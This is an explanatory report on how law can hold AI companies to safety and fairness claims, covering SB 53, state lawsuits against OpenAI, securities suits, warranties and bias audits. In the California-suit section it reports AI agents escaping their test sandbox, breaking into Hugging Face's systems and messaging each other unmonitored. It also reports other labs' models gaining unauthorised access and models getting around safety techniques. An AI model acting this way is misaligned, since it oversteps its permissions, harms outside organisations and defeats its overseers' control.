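Critics disputed both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, provided it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

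The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By September 2026 the matter was still only an allegation, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI. In May, OpenAI had published a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework, specifically to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

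No court has decided how to read an ambiguous safety framework, and SB 53 has no rule on the question. If a judge treated OpenAI's framework like an advertisement, the company would be responsible for every reasonable reading of it, as Andrew Ferguson argued about the word "unbiased" in the IntelliVision case. The Midas Project's reading would then only need to be reasonable. But courts are usually reluctant to penalise someone for breaking a rule that person could plausibly have read another way, and under that approach OpenAI's reading might be enough to avoid a penalty.

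The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model, when it already knew the model's category and which safeguards were in place. If that is acceptable, a company can benefit from vague drafting by choosing the convenient meaning after seeing the test results.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of endangering the public and misleading people about how carefully it tested its models.

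According to California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that:

- it used appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products
- it had robust monitoring of its models
- it tested them in secure research environments, or "sandboxes", strong enough to stop them breaking out and doing damage
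- it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight.

Bonta alleges that these statements misled customers and the public. He says OpenAI deliberately left out or removed some of its usual protections when it experimented with models, ignored or missed signs for weeks that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

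These are allegations, but Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", which is hard to reconcile with constant oversight. The state will still have to show exactly what OpenAI told the public, when it said it, and whether reasonable people would have taken it to cover these tests.

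The case has two legal grounds. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta's 2025 advisory mentioned in connection with claims of being free from bias. Bonta says OpenAI broke this law by misleading users and the public. The second is public nuisance, a much older doctrine covering conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to stop the harm, disgorgement (which would make OpenAI give up money it gained through the violations) and fines of $2,500 per violation. The state is also asking for the return of money that people and organisations lost, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

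The complaint's first page does not list SB 53, although that law's maximum penalty is 400 times larger than under the statutes it does list. One likely reason is that SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Another may be that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies largely to models it has released, and the models in this case were experimental. The smaller fines under the listed statutes could still add up if the court counts each person who saw a misleading assurance as a separate violation.

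OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In the statement that Smalley quotes, the company says it has since published a technical report on the incident, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a system for disclosing further problems. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

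OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But it does not rebut the deception claim, because if every major lab has trouble containing its agents, a lab that advertises secure containment needs especially good evidence. The improvements OpenAI lists all came after the statements that California calls misleading.

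In court, OpenAI could argue that words such as "robust" and "appropriate" are puffery, and that someone choosing a chatbot doesn't care how the company tests models it hasn't released. Both arguments are plausible for the general assurances but weaker for the specific ones, because an investigator can find out whether the company monitors a test.

Finding out may be slow, though. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and alleges that it sent back mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. The power to subpoena is still a state's main advantage over a watchdog here, because the evidence of whether a company kept a promise about its processes is usually in the company's files.

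The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI said, so a company that endangers the public can face such a suit even if it has never published anything about safety. Some plaintiffs outside government can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four civil-society groups did so against five AI developers in the same month, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

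### Florida's suit and the Snap cases

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is not safe for teenagers and that using it can lead to self-harm, cognitive decline and behavioural addiction. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's advertising line that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and its statement that safety is "core to our mission". OpenAI did not immediately comment on the suit, according to Fortune (2026).

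The state's claims include deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. Its deceptive practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation can be wilful even if the company did not know its conduct was deceptive, as long as it should have known.

Florida also says OpenAI's advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. One campaign showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre family farm, including by diagnosing crop problems.

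A court would probably treat the two quotations differently if it considered them separately. "Core to our mission" is a statement of values, and a company can value safety and still make a dangerous product. "Safe by default" is closer to a product claim, though "helps keep" softens it. In its misrepresentation claim, Florida relies on both together. A parent who reads that safety is central to the company, and then that its product keeps teenagers safe, may reasonably conclude that someone has checked that the product is safe. That implied claim would be stronger than either statement alone.

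In his criticism of the FTC, Kevin Moriarty pointed out that several states have also sued Snap for saying that its chatbot was safe for children. Like "unbiased", "safe" can be read in many ways. It might mean that a chatbot blocks sexual content, responds well to a child in distress, or does not encourage hours of use. Under Ferguson's reasoning about IntelliVision, a company that advertises safety without saying which kind would need evidence for every meaning a parent could reasonably infer. Because Ferguson dissented in the FTC's own Snap case, the states are more likely than the agency to test this theory.

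### Terms that regulators negotiated

OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2025 it wanted to turn that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI needed them not to object. They permitted the change in October 2025 after securing 20 concessions, which appear in OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California and a statement from Delaware.

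Under the most important concession, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees these decisions and can stop a model's release.

Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026:

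| What OpenAI agreed to | What the review found |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The committee formally asked for two delays and met no resistance, according to its chair |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The July incident raises doubts, but the public has too little information to judge |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public evidence that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company |
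| Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | After ten months, OpenAI had not named one |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | The first report was due soon |

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, described the two delays under oath in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said other releases had also slipped because the committee asked for more information. Biddle and colleagues argue that a good test of an ethics office's power is whether it has ever refused its approval. By that standard, this committee has more power than Google's short-lived advisory council had. Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, or why.

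Other findings are less encouraging. Kolter was the only person on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, but they joined both boards and run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The committee's members work part-time. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told them about earlier failures to contain agents, including one in which the agents had been exchanging messages since May.

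The group was not a neutral reviewer, since it considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public", and it had to work from public sources. The committee may have staff even though there is no public evidence of them. But the group's difficulty also shows a limit of this approach. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell when the directors must put the mission first. The attorneys general can ask OpenAI, but when Bonta went to court in November, he announced a case about unfair competition and nuisance, not breach of the memorandum.

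### When the company writes the promise

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because every sentence in a framework can cost them money. OpenAI's two documents suggest how this might work. Its older Preparedness Framework is still in effect, but Not For Private Gain calls the Frontier Governance Framework, the one written for SB 53, a "watered-down version" and lists several commitments that did not survive:

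- The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI research. The newer document does not.
- OpenAI commits in the older document to working with outside evaluators. In the newer one, it "may solicit and obtain input" from them.
- The older document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The newer one leaves this out.
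- Models that OpenAI uses only internally come under the older document, while the newer one is largely about models it releases.

OpenAI may have written one document just to meet a legal requirement, while keeping its fuller policy. Documents from a single company are not enough to show that SB 53 caused the difference. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's strictest promises are in the document that now seems to carry less legal risk.

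OpenAI has partly kept its safety commitments. It paused some training and testing of Astra, then unreleased, when the model approached critical capability in cyber operations. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was supposed to set out safeguards for that level before any model reached it, and it hadn't done so when OpenAI gave Astra that designation. The company had not changed the framework since April 2025. This did not necessarily break its promise, which was only to review the document at least once a year and "potentially" update it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would update the framework and add safeguards.

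SB 53 does limit how far a company can exploit this freedom. A framework must address all ten subjects, so leaving out internal use, for example, could be a violation. The ban on misleading statements also covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework when it did not, it might still be liable.

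The law does much less to stop a company from withdrawing a promise. The company must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the justification. If SB 53 had covered Google's weapons pledge, Google could still have deleted it, and the blog post about democracies leading in AI might have been enough justification.

Consumer law is better at dealing with withdrawn promises. Deleting a claim does not undo the deception of people who already read it, so California could still sue OpenAI over its old pages about sandboxes even if the company rewrote them all tomorrow. Consumer law is weaker against vague promises, and each successful case over a specific assurance gives other companies a reason to replace "we monitor every test" with "we take safety seriously".

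OpenAI can't write or drop the restructuring terms on its own, so on paper they are the strongest of these promises. They exist only because OpenAI needed two states to let it restructure. A company that never asks for permission doesn't have to make such concessions, and OpenAI has less reason to offer new ones now that it has restructured. It reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its powers after the sale.

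### The EU's code of practice

The European Union leaves less of the drafting to companies. Independent experts wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, in consultation with developers, academics and civil-society groups. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" whether they sign or not. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it another way.

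Signatories with such models must write a safety framework, much as in California, but the code specifies more of its contents. Each signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office access to the unredacted framework.

Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will use them fully.

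The code leaves some important choices to companies, such as how much risk is acceptable, though they must justify that decision to the AI Office. A European framework can therefore be vague too, but a regulator can reject it as inadequate, while a Californian judge can ask only whether the company covered the required subjects, followed its own framework and told the truth.

### Do these rules reach fairness promises?

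SB 53 doesn't cover fairness promises. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model must also have helped someone make weapons of mass destruction, committed something like a serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not meet this definition. A developer could add a chapter on bias to its framework, but SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so ignoring that chapter would probably carry no more legal risk than ignoring a page on the developer's website.

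OpenAI's restructuring terms are not much more useful. A mission to benefit "all of humanity" presumably includes treating people fairly, but the specific duties concern safety and security. The EU's code comes closer to covering fairness, because systemic risks under the AI Act include serious effects on fundamental rights, and signatories must look for risks beyond the four that the code names. Discrimination on a large enough scale could qualify. Separate rules in the Act require developers of AI for areas such as hiring to check their data for bias, regardless of what they have promised.

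Consumer law is the law that applies most clearly to fairness claims. The FTC has used it against IntelliVision's product claim, and California says its own law covers similar claims. If the courts accept Bonta's case against OpenAI, the same reasoning should apply to statements about process. A vendor that tells customers "we monitor our hiring tool for bias" when nobody does would be in much the same position as a developer that advertised oversight of tests it was not watching. The vendor would be harder to hold liable if it had written "we will monitor our hiring tool for bias", because that is only a promise about the future.

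## What can investors, customers and competitors do about a false ethics claim?

Private parties can act on a false ethics claim without waiting for a regulator. Investors can sue if they lose money when the truth comes out, and business customers can enforce promises they wrote into a contract. Consumers can sue over advertising that led them to buy something, and competitors can challenge claims that take away their sales. All of these lawsuits protect the claimant's own money. The people a biased system treats unfairly have often bought nothing from the company and own no shares in it, so they usually have to rely on discrimination law instead.

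### What investors must prove

Most US securities fraud suits rely on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. Writing for a federal appeals court in New York, Cabranes (2019), in *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, listed what investors have to allege:

- a false or misleading statement, or an omission, about something material
- scienter, meaning a wrongful state of mind
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security
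- reliance on the statement
- an economic loss
- a causal link between the falsehood and the loss

A statement is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell the shares.

Scienter usually means that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Investors must allege specific facts suggesting scienter, normally before they can demand the company's internal documents, which makes process promises especially hard to sue over. The requirement also protects a sincere company that never funds its fairness work. Investors would have had an easier case against IntelliVision, which kept claiming zero bias despite its government test results, if it had sold shares to the public.

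Investors who win a lawsuit can recover roughly the amount by which the false statement inflated the price they paid for their shares. If a biased product sells well and news of the bias doesn't move the share price, they have no claim, even if the product harmed many people.

### When an ethics code is puffery

In December 2014 the health insurer Cigna published a code of ethics that included "a responsibility to act with integrity in all we do". Between April 2014 and December 2015, the company received more than 75 compliance notices from the agency that oversees Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. In January 2016 the agency suspended enrolment in Cigna's Medicare plans, and Cigna's shares fell about 3% over four days.

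Shareholders sued and lost. Cabranes called the code a "textbook example" of puffery, because general declarations about integrity are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He thought the statements about compliance "policies and procedures" in Cigna's annual reports were generic too, and Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about how complicated the rules were.

He contrasted them with a 2014 case in which the same court let investors sue JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker, over its statements about pollution. JinkoSolar's prospectus had described its waste-treatment equipment, its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day and its record of no fines.

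Three months after the Cigna ruling, a New York trial judge allowed a suit over a code of conduct in which the jewellery retailer Signet promised to base employment decisions solely on merit. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Denies Motion For Judgment On The Pleadings* (2019) reports that nearly 200 employees had given sworn accounts of sex discrimination, including male supervisors making promotion conditional on sex. Signet's shares fell 8.3% when the press reported these accounts. The judge held that the code was specific and directly at odds with the alleged conduct, and that Signet had pointed to its policies to reassure investors after the accusations emerged. Signet later settled for $240 million, according to Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen.

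The case against Wells Fargo concerned a promise about process, the bank's publicised policy of considering a diverse range of job candidates. Courthouse News reports that investors sued in 2022, after a *New York Times* article revealed that the bank had interviewed women and people of colour for jobs it had already filled. A judge refused to dismiss the case, and Wells Fargo later argued that interest rates, not the interviews, had pushed down its shares, according to Law360's *SEB Investment Management AB et al v. Wells Fargo & Company*. The bank agreed to pay $85 million, and the judge gave final approval in May 2026 (KTMC's *Court Approves $85 Million Settlement in Wells Fargo Diversity Hiring Suit*). Banking Dive puts the average recovery at 5.6 cents a share if every eligible investor took part. The settlement compensated shareholders but not the candidates interviewed for the filled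 jobs.

Neither case involved AI, but both concerned fairness, and they suggest how courts might treat an AI company's statements. An investor suit over "We are committed to responsible AI" would probably fail, as the one over Cigna's code did. "Our bias team reviews every model before release" describes a practice, so investors have a much better case if the team reviews nothing. A company also takes a greater risk by citing its AI principles in response to a specific accusation of bias than by merely posting them on its website.

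### The SEC's AI-washing cases

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, can sue without showing that any investor relied on a false statement or lost money. In March 2024, it reached its first AI-washing settlements, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2024). It has since brought several larger cases, including one against the restaurant-technology company Presto (Cooley PubCo, 2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes others.

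| Company | Claim | What the SEC alleged or found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used client data to predict which companies would succeed | It did not have this capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient | Its software prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than rivals' | It had analysed "no actual data" | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in a parallel criminal case |
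| Presto Automation | Its AI removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | Settled in January 2025 |
| Nate | Its app completed purchases "without human intervention" | Contractors placed the orders by hand | Founder charged in April 2025, pleaded not guilty |

All of these claims were about capability. The SEC came closest to a case about fairness when it charged the founder of Joonko, a start-up that said its AI helped employers find diverse and underrepresented candidates. But it accused the founder of lying about Joonko's customers, revenue and number of candidates (SEC, 2024), not about whether its software treated anyone fairly. Quinn Emanuel note that the Nate case is the first of the AI cases to proceed towards trial, so courts have hardly tested the SEC's approach.

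The SEC is still examining what AI companies tell investors, amid worries about a bubble, according to *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026). However, it brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026 (SEC, 2026), 22% fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. By contrast, private securities class actions rose 30% in the first half of the year, according to *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026* (Randall, 2026).

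Investors have less recourse against a company that says nothing about bias. Dhanorkar (2026) points out in *Allbirds’ 600% stock surge says a lot* that the United States has no comprehensive framework requiring businesses to assess and disclose material effects of AI, such as algorithmic bias. General disclosure rules may still require a company to report a serious problem. But in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the SEC rule against misleading half-truths to sue over pure silence. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading.

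### What changes when an AI company goes public

A company becomes easier to sue when it first offers shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought those shares can recover losses if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a material falsehood. They do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, though the company can try to show that something else caused the loss. A vendor that repeats "our AI is unbiased" in its prospectus therefore takes a bigger risk than one that says it only on a sales page.

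Outsiders can also compare the prospectus with the company's other statements. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, has 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". These warnings broadly match Anthropic's earlier public statements. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

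Conflicting statements to customers and investors could help someone suing a company. Suppose a vendor tells employers that its hiring software is "bias-free" but tells investors that the same software may discriminate. A misled customer could use the statement to investors as evidence that the vendor knew its "bias-free" claim was doubtful.

But warnings also protect a company, as Cigna's did, so a long list of risks may reflect legal caution as much as candour. They give less protection if they describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook over risk disclosures that presented past misuse of users' data as hypothetical. A vendor whose own tests had found bias would face the same problem if it wrote only that bias "could" occur. Donahue likewise warns that generic risk factors can amount to AI washing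 if they do not match how a company uses data, models and suppliers.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to people who aren't investors. This is partly because bias matters in a prospectus to the extent that it could cost shareholders money.

### Fairness warranties

A business customer can avoid most of these difficulties by writing a fairness warranty into its contract, which is a promise that the product will meet a stated standard. An employer buying the screening tool described earlier might ask for these terms:

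| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | At the default cut-off, false-negative rates for men and women differ by no more than three percentage points |
| Test | An independent tester measures this every six months, and before any new version goes live, on an agreed sample of applicants |
| Audit right | The employer may inspect the test data and results, and run its own tests on the live system |
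| Remedy | The vendor must fix a breach within 30 days or refund the fees, and must cover the cost of discrimination claims that result |

If the gap reaches five points, the vendor has broken the contract, even if it acted in good faith. The parties have also agreed in advance on what "fair" means, so no court has to guess which definition a reasonable customer would have had in mind.

The choice of metric determines who bears the risk that the applicant pool will change. Selection rates depend partly on who applies, which the vendor cannot control, so the vendor will probably prefer to promise equal error rates. But measuring a false-negative rate requires knowing which rejected applicants were qualified, and an employer rarely finds out how someone it turned away would have performed. The parties may have to agree to have trained reviewers assess a sample of rejected applications.

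Without such a clause, the customer may not be able to rely on the vendor's advertising. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted, can turn a seller's factual statement about goods into a warranty, but how far it covers online software is unsettled. Vendors' standard contracts commonly disclaim warranties, cap damages at the fees paid and exclude earlier marketing from the agreement. A small employer probably can't negotiate these terms the way a large bank can.

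Some employers may not want a fairness warranty either, because testing can produce evidence of their own discrimination that a rejected applicant could use in court.

### False certification to a government buyer

A government can put the same terms in its contracts and has a stronger remedy if a supplier lies about meeting them. Under the federal False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a vendor that certified its tool as tested for bias without checking could be liable. An employee who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered, which helps bring out evidence held inside the company.

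The main obstacle is materiality. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement about compliance must matter to the government's decision to pay. If an agency keeps paying after it learns of a breach, a court will probably conclude that the requirement didn't matter. An agency can reduce this risk by making the fairness test a condition of payment and then enforcing it. A January 2025 executive order used similar terms against diversity programmes. It told agencies to require contractors to certify that they ran no illegal diversity programmes and to agree that their compliance was material under the False Claims Act.

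A supplier that falsely certified compliance with the White House's "unbiased AI" principles could in theory face the same penalties, but those principles do not require equal error rates. States could go further, since many have their own false claims laws.

### Consumers and *Kasky v. Nike*

Consumers can sue under state advertising laws, usually for a refund or the difference between what they paid and what the product was worth. They generally have to show that they saw a misleading claim and lost money because of it. Someone whose home security system used IntelliVision's software might struggle to show this, because IntelliVision made its claims on its own website and to trade customers. Users of a free chatbot have paid nothing, and many paying customers have accepted terms that require individual arbitration, which rules out a class action.

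A company might also argue that its statements about fairness are not advertising. The leading case on this is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of using Asian factories that underpaid and mistreated workers. Nike denied this in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued in 1998, alleging that these denials were false. Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, so the First Amendment fully protected what it said.

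In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech, which the law can punish if it is false or misleading. The court considered who was speaking, to whom and about what. Nike sold goods, was addressing potential customers or people likely to influence them, and was making factual statements about its own operations. The dissenters objected that the ruling denied Nike the full constitutional protection its critics had. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the question. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

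Under the California court's reasoning, a blog post about how a company tests its models for bias can count as commercial speech even if the company never runs it as an advertisement. An opinion about what fairness requires would not count, because it isn't a factual statement about the business. Courts in other states don't have to follow the ruling.

Kasky could not bring the same case today. He sued on behalf of the public without claiming any loss of his own, and in 2004 California voters changed the law to require private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The case may also have discouraged disclosure. Nike cited it when it decided not to publish its corporate responsibility report for 2002, a decision similar to later greenhushing.

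### Competitors and the National Advertising Division

Competitors often have the expertise to test a rival's fairness claim and a financial reason to do so. They can sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, if a false or misleading statement of fact is likely to influence buyers and has hurt their sales or reputation. A court can order the rival to stop making the claim and to pay damages or hand over profits. But a competitor usually has to prove that the claim is false, while the FTC can act by showing that the advertiser lacked evidence for it. To disprove a claim of "zero bias", a competitor would need access to the product and enough test data to show a gap between groups.

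Challenging a claim before the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, costs less than a lawsuit. It also favours the challenger more, because the NAD expects the advertiser to produce its evidence. The NAD can only recommend changes, but if a company refuses to cooperate, it may refer the case to the FTC. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes three of the NAD's AI cases. The NAD questioned Apple's use of "Available Now" for unreleased features, and a Google video that implied its Gemini model worked more smoothly than it might in practice. It also criticised Microsoft for supporting productivity claims with users' perceptions instead of objective data.

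These cases were about capability too, but the reasoning about Microsoft would also apply to fairness claims. A survey showing that recruiters think a tool is fair would not support a claim that it is. Competitors may still be reluctant to bring such a challenge, because attacking a rival's "unbiased" label invites questions about their own.

### The people who bought nothing

An applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool usually hasn't seen the vendor's advertising and didn't buy the tool. The same is true of someone refused a loan by a bank that bought its scoring system from another company. Neither can easily claim to have relied on a promise of fairness or to have lost money buying the product. The vendor's contract with the employer could give applicants the right to enforce its fairness warranty, but vendors have good reason to refuse such a term.

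Discrimination law applies regardless of what a company promised. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday denies discriminating.

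In 2024 the court allowed Mobley to argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent, which could make a vendor directly liable under laws written mainly for employers. In 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 and over join his age claim. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, which the judge called "odd".

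If Mobley wins, he could get compensation and perhaps an order to change the software. The result would not establish whether Workday had kept any promise about fairness, because the legal test for discrimination differs from the test for a false claim. An employer can sometimes defend unequal selection rates by showing that its criteria are necessary for the job, so a tool might be lawful even if it was misleading to call it "unbiased". A vendor could also lose a discrimination case without ever having mentioned fairness.

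A discrimination suit can still expose a false promise. Sworn accounts from employees suing over discrimination supported the investors' case against Signet. A similar suit could bring evidence about an AI vendor's error rates to its shareholders and customers.

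## Can audits, certificates and labels back up a fairness promise?

An independent audit can show that a tool met a particular fairness standard on the data the auditor examined. How far that supports a company's promise depends on who chose the standard and the data, and often the company chose both. Certificates tend to cover even less, because many concern how a company manages its AI rather than how its products treat people.

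### How an audit works

An algorithmic audit compares an automated system, or the organisation that runs it, with a standard and reports the result. The auditor and the client have to settle six things, and each gives the client a chance to avoid bad news.

| Step | What they settle | How a client can get a cleaner result |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which product, version and use the audit covers | Submit the least controversial product |
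| Access | Whether the auditor can test the live system, read its code or only see documents | Offer documents and interviews |
| Data | Whose results the auditor analyses | Leave out a bad year, or mix in other customers' results |
| Metric | Which measure of fairness the auditor calculates | Pick the one on which the tool does best |
| Threshold | How large a gap counts as failure | Set no limit, or set it after seeing the results |
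| Report | Who gets to read the findings | Publish a summary, or nothing |

Honest auditors can check very different things and still call the result an audit. Dhanorkar points out that one auditor might test a system on many demographic groups and check its training data, while another reads the company's documents and accepts its explanations.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit as proof of good conduct. Goodman and Trehu (2022) describe the problem in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. They argue that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company is complying with laws and norms, and may even hide the fact that it isn't. They want anyone who relies on an audit, or writes a law requiring one, to ask four questions:

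- **Who** is the auditor? It could be the company's own staff, a firm it hired, a regulator or an outsider working without permission.
- **What** did they audit? A model may pass while the managers who act on its scores discriminate.
- **Why** did they do it? An audit for compliance with one law may ignore harms that the law doesn't cover.
- **How** did they do it? Without a shared standard, nobody can repeat the audit or compare it with another.

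Two early audits of hiring software show how much the answers matter.

HireVue sells software that assesses job candidates from recorded video interviews, and a privacy group had complained to the FTC about it. The company hired ORCAA, an auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and in January 2021 it announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit may have been sound, but the announcement claimed more than ORCAA had tested. ORCAA had examined only one use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the report did not support a claim about all of HireVue's assessments. The audit hadn't covered facial analysis, the most criticised feature, which HireVue said it had dropped. HireVue also restricted how readers could use the report.

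Pymetrics, which screened candidates using computer games, let researchers at Northeastern University examine its source code and data. They published the results as *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021). Pymetrics had said that it checked each model against the four-fifths rule before using it, and the researchers found that it did. Critics noted that Pymetrics had paid for the audit and that four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The researchers also didn't test whether the games predicted how well anyone would do the job.

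The Pymetrics audit is still the better model. It tested a specific promise about process, and the researchers published their methods and disclosed the funding, so readers could see what the audit left out. It was good evidence that Pymetrics ran the check it said it ran, though it did little to show that the company hired fairly.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

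The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. For the screening tool described earlier, group B's ratio would be 0.53, far below the four-fifths rule's 0.8. But the law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish the 0.53 and keep using the tool, at least until someone sued under discrimination law.

If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median. If 500 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups do so, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, with 130 from one group and 70 from the other, the ratio that matters to applicants is the one for interviews, which is 0.54, and the auditor doesn't have to report it.

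The law covers only race, ethnicity and sex, so an audit of Workday's software under it would not test for the age and disability discrimination that Derek Mobley alleges.

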